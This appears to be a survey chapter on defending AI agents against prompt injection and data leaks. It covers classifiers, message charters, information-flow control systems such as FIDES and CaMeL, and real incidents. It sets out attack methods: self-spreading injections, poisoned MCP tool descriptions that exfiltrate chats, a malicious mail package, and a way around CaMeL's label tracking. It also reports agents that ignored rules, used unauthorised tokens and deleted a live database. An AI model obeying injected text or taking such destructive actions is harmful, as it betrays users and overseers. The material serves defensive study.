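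With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, 19 of 72 attempts spread, and DonkeyRail missed eight of them. One reworded message scored 0.013, far below the alarm threshold of 0.5, yet both later agents followed it.

The detector also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. Nearly all the false alarms came from tasks where the user had asked the agent to quote a record or reuse a template, and every reply that did so in full set off the detector. The mail assistant would often cause the same problem by quoting a customer's letter in its answer. When Xiao tried a stricter threshold, the false alarms fell to 15, but the detector caught only one of the 19 spreading messages.

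An instruction can also persist in a file, without a suspicious message. The attack in *AgentWorm* (2026) writes itself into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that the agent's software loads at the start of every session. From then on, the infected agent adds the attack to its messages in shared channels. A filter limited to messages and tool results wouldn't examine the file when it loads. A check on the tool call that writes the file could stop the attack before it becomes permanent.

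### One filter on every message

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, applied the same filter to every message entering or leaving an agent in a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. The filter checked each message's format and length and used a small classifier to look for instructions. They ran the attacks on three models from 2024 and reported the highest success rate.

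| Route of the injection | No extra defence | Same filter at every boundary | Signed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 8.4% | 19% |
| Tool results | 43% | 9.5% | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 31% | 2.8% |
| Manipulation of the coordinating agent | 28% | 22% | 18% |

The filter worked well on tool results but made no difference to messages between agents, where a symmetric check seems most natural. Paul and Nandy don't explain this. One likely reason is that agents legitimately give each other instructions all the time. An instruction to fetch a file is suspicious in a company report but ordinary in a message from a coordinating agent.

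Message signing worked much better on that route. Each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of which agents contributed to it, and the receiver sets aside anything unsigned. This stops text forged to look like it came from another agent. Signing alone shouldn't stop a hijacked agent from signing a harmful message, so the fall to 2.8 per cent is surprisingly large for attacks that include poisoned replies from compromised agents.

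### MAS-Guard: separate checks inside each agent, shared rules between them

Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, a recent guardrail system from Oracle, combine both designs. Inside each agent, one language model does all the checking, but it gets different instructions and information at each checkpoint:

| Checkpoint | What the model looks for | What happens if it finds a problem |
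|---|---|---|
| User message | An attempt to override the agent's instructions or get around its restrictions | The software blocks the message |
| Tool result | Text that gives the agent orders instead of information | The software blocks the result |
| Tool call | An action that doesn't fit what the user wants | The software asks for confirmation |

The tool-call check skips calls that the developer has marked as read-only. None of the three checks examines the agent's final reply.

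For messages between agents, the system uses a "charter" in which the developer describes each agent's role and what it may send and receive. Software checks every message against the sender's output rules and the receiver's input rules. The two sets of rules share a format but can differ in content. In one sample charter, a market analysis agent may receive messages on any topic but may not send messages claiming approval that no authorised person gave.

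Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard on six benchmarks. The overall attack success rate fell from 27.1 to 4.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Terra, from 30.6 to 4.2 per cent with Muse-Glimmer-30B and from 30.9 to 8.8 per cent with Grok 4.3. Benign utility fell by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. The researchers also turned off parts of the system to show where each one helped. The table gives attack success rates for GPT-5.6 Terra.

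| Benchmark | Main threat | No guardrail | Checks inside agents | Content rules for messages | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | Attacks that spread between agents | 24.0% | 23.8% | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| AgentLeak | Private data leaking between agents and to tools | 23.1% | 10.2% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| ASB (Agent Security Bench) | Injections and harmful tools | 44.6% | 15.0% | 36.6% | 13.2% |
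| OverThink | Documents that make a model waste effort | 34.5% | 0.0% | 34.6% | 0.0% |

The checks inside agents stopped most attacks that came from users and tools but almost none that spread between agents. Nearly all the blocks on attacks between agents came from the message rules. In one case, an attacker posed as the director of an online school and turned a request for one student's quiz into a request for every student's records. The internal checks let this through because it read like an ordinary request, but the message rules blocked it because it went beyond the authorised task.

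The message rules succeed partly because they contain information that a general filter lacks. For AgentLeak, each charter listed the data fields that the agents could and couldn't share in that task. A company would have to write and maintain such rules for its own agents. Checks based on these rules can still be wrong. In one harmless AgentLeak task, MAS-Guard blocked a request for exactly the fields the charter allowed. If a check takes longer than 45 seconds, the software lets the message through, so an attacker might get past the checks by slowing them down.

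### Commercial content filters

Companies that buy a guardrail usually get a general content filter, which a developer can run on both user messages and model replies. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is a small model that sorts text into categories of harm. Yang (2026) points out in *AgentTrust* that Llama Guard moderates content and doesn't evaluate actions. Its verdict on "rm -rf /", a command to delete everything on a computer, depends on the surrounding text and not on whether the deletion can be undone. Running the same filter on tool calls would therefore leave much of the outbound risk uncovered. Yang develops a competing guardrail, but the distinction between content and actions holds regardless.

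A developer can configure Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails once and apply it to any text through a single programming interface, but AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends different filters for inputs and outputs. AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs* identifies prompt injection as the main concern for inputs, and personal data and credentials as the main concern for outputs. It lists messages between agents under both. AWS also recommends setting each filter's strictness by how likely and how damaging the problem is, rather than making every filter equally strict.

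Bedrock Guardrails can check tool results, but a company that has bought it may not use it for that. At the second of AWS's five maturity levels, a company runs Guardrails mainly on users' messages and final replies, and covers tool results and messages between agents inconsistently. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* calls retrieved outside content the most commonly missed input and recommends scanning it before the model reads it. OpenAI's input and output guardrails leave a similar gap. A product that checks "inputs and outputs" can therefore still miss the email that starts an attack like EchoLeak.

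### What a second set of checks costs

In the mail task, a developer who looks for injections only in inputs and for leaks only in outputs runs eight checks. Checking every input and output for both takes sixteen. At the speed of Datadog's checker, this would double the delay to between 23 and 35 seconds. Paul and Nandy's classifier needs 12 milliseconds per message, so sixteen runs would take about a fifth of a second. Delay is therefore a good reason to avoid checking in both directions with large language models, but not with small classifiers or fixed patterns.

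False alarms are harder to avoid. Paul and Nandy report a false positive rate of 2.3 per cent. In their example of a task with fifteen messages between agents, this gives about a 29 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if errors are independent. Checking each message both when it leaves one agent and when it reaches the next wouldn't help much, because the same classifier will normally give the same result on unchanged text, repeating its false alarms and misses. A second check is useful only if someone could have altered the message on the way, or if the receiver can't trust the sender's check.

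A check can also cause false alarms when there are almost no attacks for it to find. In Xiao's test, the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol didn't pass on the planted instruction in any of 72 attempts. DonkeyRail still flagged 98 of Sol's 192 legitimate replies, more than it did with Luna, because Sol was better at quoting accurately when asked. *Mind Viruses* (2026) also reports that stronger Claude models tend to resist text that tells them to spread it. As models improve, searching all their outgoing messages for injections may catch fewer attacks while causing just as many false alarms. MAS-Guard limits this problem on tool calls by skipping those that only read data.

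### Reading the reply together with the prompt

Even two good filters can miss an attack that is recognisable only when the input and output are checked together. Anthropic's earlier system, which had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply, had this problem with jailbreaks meant to obtain information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to address it.

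In the first, the attacker scatters a forbidden question across a long program and asks the model to reassemble it, so no single part of the prompt looks harmful. In the second, the attacker gets the model to use code words, such as calling chemicals "food flavorings". The reply then looks harmless to a classifier that hasn't read the prompt that set up the code words.

Anthropic replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt, then checks the reply together with the prompt as the model writes it. Two later versions add a first stage that uses little compute to select exchanges for closer examination. In the final version, this stage reads the model's internal activity and selects about 5.5 per cent of traffic. Anthropic paid testers to attack all four systems and counted a flaw as serious when a single method obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden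 questions.

| System | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost | Refused user traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Exchange, two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had about half the rate of flaws and refused fewer ordinary requests, but used 50 per cent more computing power. The flaw comparison rests on few cases: at the old rate, testers would have found about four flaws in 226,000 attempts, so finding two could be luck. Across all three systems that check the prompt and reply together, testers found eight flaws, when about nineteen would be expected at the old rate. That is stronger evidence, although the later systems also used newer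 classifiers. The drop in computing power came mostly from the lightweight first stage and other efficiency improvements, not from checking the prompt and reply together.

These tests involved chat, not agents with tools, and the user was the attacker. The equivalent for an agent would be a check that reads the tool results along with the proposed tool call. Such a check on Copilot's replies could have traced the web address in EchoLeak to the attacker's email. But the attacker's text might also manipulate the check, which is why Anthropic withholds tool results from auto mode's classifier.

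Even a check that reads everything may lack the information it needs. Xiao shows that two identical conversations can call for different decisions if different rules apply. For example, one firm may let its assistant send customer files to an outside auditor while another forbids it. The request, the files and the email could be identical in both cases, so a classifier also needs the firm's rule to decide correctly.

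## Outbound rules that depend on what came in: information-flow control

A guardrail model that reads tool results along with a proposed tool call can trace where a value came from, but an attacker's text can also manipulate that model. Information-flow control tracks where values came from without using a model to judge any text. Software labels data as it enters, copies the labels to whatever the agent derives from that data, and uses the labels to decide what may go out. Labels can record the connections that no check could make in EchoLeak, where the address in the reply came from an outside email and contained internal data.

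### Secrecy and integrity as mirror images

The idea comes from military computing. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula modelled secrecy with two rules. A program may not read data above its security level or write to a place below that level, where people without clearance could read the result. Kenneth Biba reversed both rules to protect integrity. Under his rules, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy.

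Under Biba's strict rules, a trusted mail assistant could never open a stranger's email. A more lenient version of Biba's model lets a program read untrustworthy data but then lowers the program's trust level to match, so it can no longer change anything trusted. Label-based defences for agents mostly follow this version, letting the agent read anything but restricting its later actions according to what it has read.

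### How FIDES labels what an agent reads

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted. The other lists who may read it, which for an email could be its sender and recipients.

When an agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any of the data is, and only people who may read all of the data may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. Nobody can reliably trace which parts of its context a language model used, so FIDES gives each output the combined label of the whole context.

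Before a tool call runs, software tests the labels against two rules:

- **Trusted decision:** a call with consequences, such as a payment, may run only if no untrusted data could have influenced it.
- **Permitted readers:** a call that sends data may run only if every recipient may read that data.

A developer can require both rules for a tool, or only one. The rule on readers only limits where the agent can send data after an injection has steered it. As Costa and colleagues point out, it doesn't stop the injection from steering the agent.

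With only labels and rules, one email from a stranger would stop the agent from making payments for the rest of the session. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted data from the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. It stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. If the user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the planner can pass the variable to the send tool without reading the emails. If the user wants a summary, a second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and puts its summary in another variable.

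Sometimes the planner needs information before it can choose its next step, such as whether any of the emails contains a meeting request. The second model can then answer in a fixed format, in this case yes or no. A developer may let the planner act on such an answer, because a single bit cannot carry an injected instruction. The planner can also read the full contents of a variable, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted.

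### One private file, one public page and two emails

Suppose Priya asks an agent to summarise her private notes on a supplier and to look at the supplier's public website. Only Priya may read the notes. The agent reads both texts directly, without hiding either in a variable, and the labels on its context change as it goes:

| The agent has read | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's request | Trusted | Everyone |
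| The private notes | Trusted | Priya |
| The public web page | Untrusted | Priya |

The page changes the trust label, but the list of readers stays the same because the context still contains the notes. The agent now proposes to email the summary to Priya, and then to an address it found on the page.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a follow-up from Microsoft, require a call that sends data to satisfy at least one of the two rules. Under that policy, the rule on readers decides both cases:

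| Proposed email | Trusted decision? | Permitted readers? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary to Priya | No | Yes | The software sends it |
| Summary to the address on the page | No | No | The software blocks it or asks Priya |

If Priya had told the agent to send the notes to her accountant, who isn't on the list of readers, the rule on trusted decisions would let the software send them before the agent opened the web page. Until then, only Priya could have prompted the decision. A stricter policy that required every email to satisfy both rules would block even the email to Priya once the agent had read the page.

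If FIDES hides the page in a variable, the context stays trusted and the email to Priya satisfies both rules. The address from the page keeps its untrusted label wherever the planner puts it, so the second email still fails if the developer requires email recipients to be trusted.

Two filters without any memory of earlier steps could get both emails wrong. The inbound filter finds an ordinary contact address on the web page and lets it through. The outbound filter then searches each email for private data. It blocks the email to Priya because it quotes an account number from her notes, but allows the one to the stranger because the agent has reworded everything in it. The outbound filter has no record of who may read the notes or where the stranger's address came from.

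### CaMeL: a plan written before the agent reads anything

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, also separates planning from reading, an arrangement Willison had proposed two years earlier. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it handles a request to look up Bob's address in the user's latest email and remind him of a meeting:

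1. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The program fetches the last email.
3. A reader model, which has no tools, finds Bob's address in the email and returns it.
4. Before the reminder goes out, the software running the program checks where the address came from.

The last step closes a gap in Willison's original proposal. An injection in the email can't add a step to the program, but it can make the model that reads the email return the attacker's address as Bob's. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its source and who may read it, and derived values inherit those tags. An address taken from an email is untrusted, so the program may use it only if the user's rules already list it as a trusted recipient. Otherwise, CaMeL asks the user.

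CaMeL writes its whole program in advance, whereas FIDES chooses one step at a time and can open a variable if it can't proceed otherwise. CaMeL's stricter separation also improves privacy, because the planner's vendor receives the user's request but none of the emails or files. The reader's task is easier, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it.

CaMeL's rules apply to one tool call at a time, so *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules that cover a whole run. Such a rule could require, for example, that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts CaMeL to teams of agents.

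### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the model. They counted 152 successful attacks on an unprotected agent, 21 on FIDES with only its data hiding turned on, and none when its rules were also on.

The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
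|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and rules, nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent that has to obey the same rules (the middle row). Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completes 84.3 per cent of tasks and FIDES completes 50.0 per cent.

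Some of this loss comes from the model rather than the rules. GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 handled variables better and raised FIDES's result in the travel tasks from 41 to 68 per cent.

Tests of CaMeL agree on its security but not on how many tasks it completes. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report a benign utility of 53.6 per cent on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable but gives no figures.

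The disagreement may be partly because the tests enforced different rules. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility in AgentDojo's banking tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues object to comparing these systems with an agent that acts freely. In practice, they argue, a developer who worries about injections makes the agent ask a person before each action with consequences. The useful question is then how much an agent can do without asking. They compared four agents on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini:

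| Agent | Tasks completed without asking anyone |
|---|---|
| Asks before every action with consequences | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a label rule fails | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA, the successor to FIDES, shows the planner which labels and rules apply, so the planner can avoid opening a variable when doing so would block a later step. With the newer o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 in total) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 against 75.7 per cent).

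Asking people for approval less often is an advantage, since frequent requests make them careless. But PRUDENTIA's security on AgentDojo also depends on how people respond when asked. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would refuse every action caused by an injection, which is optimistic given how rarely paid testers refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

### Coarser versions: Chrome's site lists and the Rule of Two

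A web browser can keep track of sites, though it can't label every sentence on every page. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design for the browser's Gemini agent. For each task, Chrome keeps one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. An agent planning a dinner could read a recipe site but fill in forms only on the grocery shop's site. A separate check, which doesn't read web content, decides whether a new site is relevant enough to join a list.

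Chrome can use the lists to withhold content from the agent if it comes from a site on neither list, including advertisements embedded in a permitted page. The agent can pass what it reads only to the sites where it may type. But within those limits, Chrome doesn't track which data goes where. If a task requires the agent to type in both the user's webmail and a public forum, the lists alone wouldn't stop an injection on the forum from making the agent post the user's emails there.

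Chrome has other checks for such cases. A separate model compares each proposed action with the user's goal. Like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, it doesn't read the web content itself. Chrome also asks the user before the agent sends a message or makes a purchase. If the agent writes a web address itself, Chrome allows it only if the address is known to be public, much as ChatGPT's link check does.

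Google's first version of this design tracked only the sites where the agent may click and type. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in agents in early 2026. In their attack, a malicious page embeds a page from another site, such as the user's bank. When the user asks for a summary, an injection makes the agent copy the bank's text into a form that sends it to the attacker. They carried out the whole attack only on ChatGPT Atlas, but found that Chrome with Gemini also met the conditions for it if an injection succeeded. A working list of sites the agent may read should keep the bank's text from the agent, unless the task involves the bank.

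Meta's Agents Rule of Two is coarser still, because it treats a whole session as one unit. Priya's agent reads an outside page, can access private notes and can send email, so it has all three properties that Meta lists. Meta's rule would require supervision for both the email to Priya and the one to the stranger. Labels allow the first and stop the second, but a developer can apply Meta's rule without labelling anything.

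Meta allows an agent to change its combination of properties during a session if the change breaks an attack chain. For example, an agent could first browse the web without access to private data. Software would then permanently turn off its outside communication and give it access to internal systems. An injection from the web might still be in the context, but the agent could no longer send out private data.

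In a comment under *New prompt injection papers*, an online discussion of the rule, Willison objects that the rule treats an agent as safe if it reads untrusted content and can change things but has no access to private data. Such an agent may still do damage. FIDES covers this case with its rule on trusted decisions, which blocks a deletion prompted by a web page whether or not the agent has read anything secret.

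### When everything becomes untrusted or private

Labels get more restrictive as an agent reads, and most tasks soon involve outside text. This seriously limits the agent with labels and rules but no hiding, which completed only 20 per cent of the Slack tasks. Hiding data in variables raised that figure to 47.6 per cent.

Kolluri and colleagues add another remedy, letting the user vouch for a piece of data. Suppose a harmless email lists ten tasks that each require an action with consequences. The user would have to approve each action after the agent opens the email, but vouching for the email first reduces the ten approvals to one. However, a user who overlooks an injection in the email also approves the injected instructions.

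The list of permitted readers can shrink in the same way. If the mail assistant reads two customers' files in one session, neither customer may read text based on both files, so the rule on readers would then block every letter to either customer. The firm could avoid this by starting a new session for each customer or by hiding each file in its own variable. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately don't let users remove secrecy labels from data altogether, because whether someone may share private information usually depends on the particular message.

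### Someone has to supply the labels

AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues had to add them. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company can't label its data that way, because it doesn't know in advance where attackers will write. If it wrongly marks a shared document as trusted, the rules will let an injection in that document trigger a payment.

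Companies can derive some labels from information they already have. File permissions show who may read a file, and mail servers can often verify a sender's address. These labels are approximate. For example, an email may have legitimately reached people other than its original recipients. The rules may take less work than the labels. Costa and colleagues used three general rules for all of AgentDojo's tools. But CaMeL's developers list the work of writing and maintaining policies among its main limitations, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can manage it.

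Good labels can also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. If the firm records each customer as a permitted reader of that customer's own file, the rule on readers stops the mail assistant from sending one customer's bank details to another with a similar name. But the firm would have to apply that rule to every email, because under the policy that allows any email satisfying either rule, an agent in a trusted context could still send the wrong file.

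### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

An agent can forward an email without reading it, but it has to read a to-do list to follow it. Costa and colleagues found that the right sequence of steps depends on what the agent reads in about 43 per cent of AgentDojo's Slack tasks and 44 per cent of its banking tasks, compared with 5 per cent of the office tasks. In many banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow the instructions in it. When the file is a bill, FIDES blocks the payment because it can't distinguish a genuine bill from one the attacker has altered. CaMeL does worst on tasks where the steps depend on what the agent reads, and completed none of those in Li and colleagues' AgentDyn.

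In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried to keep CaMeL's fixed plan by making it much longer. Their agent operates a computer through its screen and can't know in advance whether, say, a cookie notice will cover the page, so the planner writes a branch for each situation it can foresee. An average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57 per cent of the performance that leading models achieve without a fixed plan.

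An injection can't add a new action, because the planner has already written every branch, but it can still influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, so the plan's step for closing such notices took the agent to the attacker's site. Rules based on labels are hard to apply here because a click can do anything from closing a notice to confirming a payment.

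A developer can also keep the agent flexible by giving up the guarantee. Wen and colleagues did this in AGENTSYS, where the main agent chooses each step based on the values its isolated workers return.

### Leaks that the labels don't record

An agent can reveal a secret through its choice of actions, even if the secret never appears in a tool call. Paul's website obtained a name from Claude this way, one link at a time. FIDES tracks data that moves directly into a tool call but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choices. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because preventing such leaks would mean forbidding nearly every visible action once an agent had read something private.

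CaMeL does track some of these choices. If a program says "send an email if the balance is above £10,000", CaMeL blocks the email, because sending it would reveal something about the balance. Garby and colleagues found a way around this. The program sets two public values, A and B, to "yes". If the balance is above £10,000, it changes A to "no". If A is still "yes", it changes B to "no". It then sends an email if B is still "yes". The email goes out only when the balance is high. In that case the program has not changed B, so B still has its public label and CaMeL allows the email.

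Another leak is in the code that restarts a program after CaMeL blocks it. Whether a run ends in a block can depend on a secret, so each run can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about that secret. Twenty answers are enough to determine any whole-pound balance below £1 million.

An attacker would probably struggle to exploit either flaw, because CaMeL's planner doesn't read outside text and has no reason to write such programs. But the flaws show that a rule based on labels can fail if the software tracks the labels incorrectly. Garby and colleagues therefore designed a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that secret data can't affect a program's public results except through whether the program finishes. An agent they built in this language resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and completed about as many tasks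 as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off.

### Correct labels on a misleading answer

In FIDES, an injection in an email can make the model that writes summaries return an empty one. The planner then sends that summary to the right person, and the rules allow it because the user asked for the summary to be sent and the recipient may read it. Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that only change text as successes, so the zero successful attacks they report for FIDES do not cover this kind.

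A developer could require the text of a message to be trusted as well, but then the agent could never send a summary of a stranger's email. A less restrictive option is to show the user which parts of an answer came from outside, since the labels already record this. The user still has to judge whether the outside text is true. If the supplier's web page gives a false price, the agent can repeat it in the email to Priya without breaking either rule.

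## Harms that injection filters and leak filters both miss

A simpler and more common setup than FIDES's rules filters inputs for planted instructions and outputs for private data. It would also miss a false price on a supplier's website, and it would have missed several recent incidents. Some of these involved neither a planted instruction nor a leak. Others involved one or both, but at a point where neither filter runs.

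### A mail tool that copied every message to its author

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which programs called MCP servers provide the tools. One such server, postmark-mcp, sent email through the mail service Postmark. Koi, a security company, found that the package's author had copied Postmark's official code and published it under the same name on npm, a public collection of software packages. The first fifteen versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025 according to The Hacker News (2025), added one line that blind-copied every email to an outside address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, confirms the version and the method.

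Suppose the mail assistant uses this package to write to a customer. The tool call contains the right address and only what the customer needs to know, so the leak filter and a list of permitted recipients would both let it through. The tool adds the hidden recipient after these checks have run, then returns an ordinary confirmation, in which the injection filter finds nothing. A rule about network addresses probably wouldn't help either, because the tool has to contact Postmark to send any email.

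The firm could have prevented the theft by staying on a version it had reviewed and comparing each new version with the old one before installing it, which makes a single added line easy to find. Koi, which sells this kind of review, says its software flagged the change automatically. A recipient check at the mail service would also have worked, because the message includes the hidden address by the time it gets there.

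Koi guesses that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the package, assuming that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Download counts usually include repeat and automatic downloads, so the true number may be much lower. The author removed the package from npm after Koi asked for an explanation, but copies already installed kept working.

### Instructions in a tool's description

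When an agent connects to an MCP server, its software requests the server's list of tools and adds their descriptions to the model's context. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that this happens before the agent calls any tool. The descriptions are neither user messages nor tool results, so a filter that checks only those two kinds of input never receives them.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated an attack that used this gap. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a malicious one, whose only tool offered a fact of the day. The user approved that tool while its description was harmless. When the malicious server started for the second time, it supplied a new description, which instructed the agent to use the WhatsApp tool to send messages to the attacker's number with the user's earlier chats attached. The agent did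 so without calling the fact-of-the-day tool.

The instructions were crude, so an injection filter might well have caught them if it had scanned descriptions. The leak filter could have checked the stolen chats, because they went out in a normal tool call, but private conversations often contain no card numbers or other recognisable patterns. A rule that compared the recipient with the person the user had named would have been more reliable.

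The user also had to confirm the message, but this gave little protection because the confirmation window showed only an unfamiliar number and the word "Hi". The stolen chats were on the same line, out of view far to the right, and the window hid its scroll bar.

Invariant Labs then put a similar instruction in an ordinary WhatsApp message. This also worked, but only after the researchers made the text imitate the format of the tool's results, and it leaked contacts instead of chats. They suspect that models give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. If so, a developer who scans only the results leaves the more effective place for an injection, the tool descriptions, unchecked.

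A poisoned tool description can also do damage without sending any data out. In Trail of Bits' example, the attacker claims in the description that the user's unusual operating system requires a certain prefix on every command. The prefix gives every account on the computer access to the user's files. Claude Desktop was among the programs that followed the instruction.

A destination allow-list doesn't help when the poisoned tool is on the list. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks suppliers' bank details through an outside service. An attacker edits the service's description to make the agent attach a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to each request. The request goes to an approved address, and the analyst using the agent gets a normal answer. Microsoft recommends data-loss prevention on the arguments of tool calls, but such software often misses text like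 a reworded summary of invoices.

Microsoft and Trail of Bits advise companies to scan tool descriptions and review any change to them. The agent's software can store a hash of each description when the user approves it, compare the hash at every connection, and refuse the tool if the two differ. This would have stopped Invariant Labs' attack at the second start. It wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, whose author didn't need to change a description because the theft was in the code, so a company has to watch the code as well as the descriptions.

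### A deleted database and no attacker

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive called this "unacceptable" and that the company then separated test databases from live ones. A similar case from 2026 is better documented because both the customer and the hosting company published accounts of it.

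PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into mismatched login credentials. According to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it in a single web request to Railway, the hosting company. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account, and the request deleted the live database within nine seconds.

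The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane confirmed the recovery of the data on the Monday. Crane had written that the backups were gone too, but Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), explains that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable.

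Neither account mentions an injection in anything the agent read. A leak filter might have detected the token in the outgoing request, but the request went to Railway, which had issued the token. Legitimate requests to Railway also carry a token, so a filter that blocked them would keep the agent from using the service. Redacting keys from the agent's inputs, as ClawGuard does, might have prevented the deletion by luck, since the agent would have had only a label to send in place of the token.

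Cursor and PocketOS had both given the agent written rules against destructive actions, but it didn't follow them. When Crane asked why, the agent quoted one of the rules and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This explanation is plausible, but a model's account of its own earlier output is weak evidence of what caused it. Crane concludes that companies have to enforce such rules in the token system and the programming interface, not in text that a model is supposed to obey.

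A narrower token would have prevented the deletion. Crane complains that Railway offered none, while Abdelwahab says tokens for a single project or environment existed but the setup process didn't make the choice clear. The two statements are partly compatible, because these tokens limit which projects someone can reach, not which operations they can perform. A classifier like the one in Claude Code's auto mode might also have blocked the request, since Anthropic tuned it on overeager actions of this kind.

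Railway chose to make the mistake reversible. Its dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted data immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same 48-hour period for API deletions. An undo period works whether the cause was an attack, an error or a runaway script, and nobody has to recognise the action as harmful beforehand. But it can't recall an email or a payment.

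Even a good check on commands can miss a deletion. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes in September 2026. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a developer had asked it to rebuild a test copy of some working files. In the copy, 614 folders were pointers to the originals, and Claude Code followed them while clearing up. The details come from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so they are less certain than those in the PocketOS case.

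A classifier could easily have approved that command, because clearing the test copy was part of the task. The harm depended on where the pointers led. An operating-system rule that let the agent change files only in the test folder would have stopped the deletion when it reached the first original file.

### False statements without an instruction

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) contrasts two advertisements that an agent might find while looking for a plane ticket. One includes an instruction to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, which an injection filter could recognise. The other promises a refund of 90 per cent of the price after three days. If false, this promise does the same damage, but it reads exactly like an honest offer. The leak filter misses the harm too, because the agent sends payment details to a shop, as in any purchase.

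Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 invented cases. In each, a search had returned an untrustworthy document, and the model had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. Some models also received a fact-check of the document's claims, a warning about its source, or both. The table shows how often some of these models included the document.

| Model | No help | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
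|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.0% | 21.7% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
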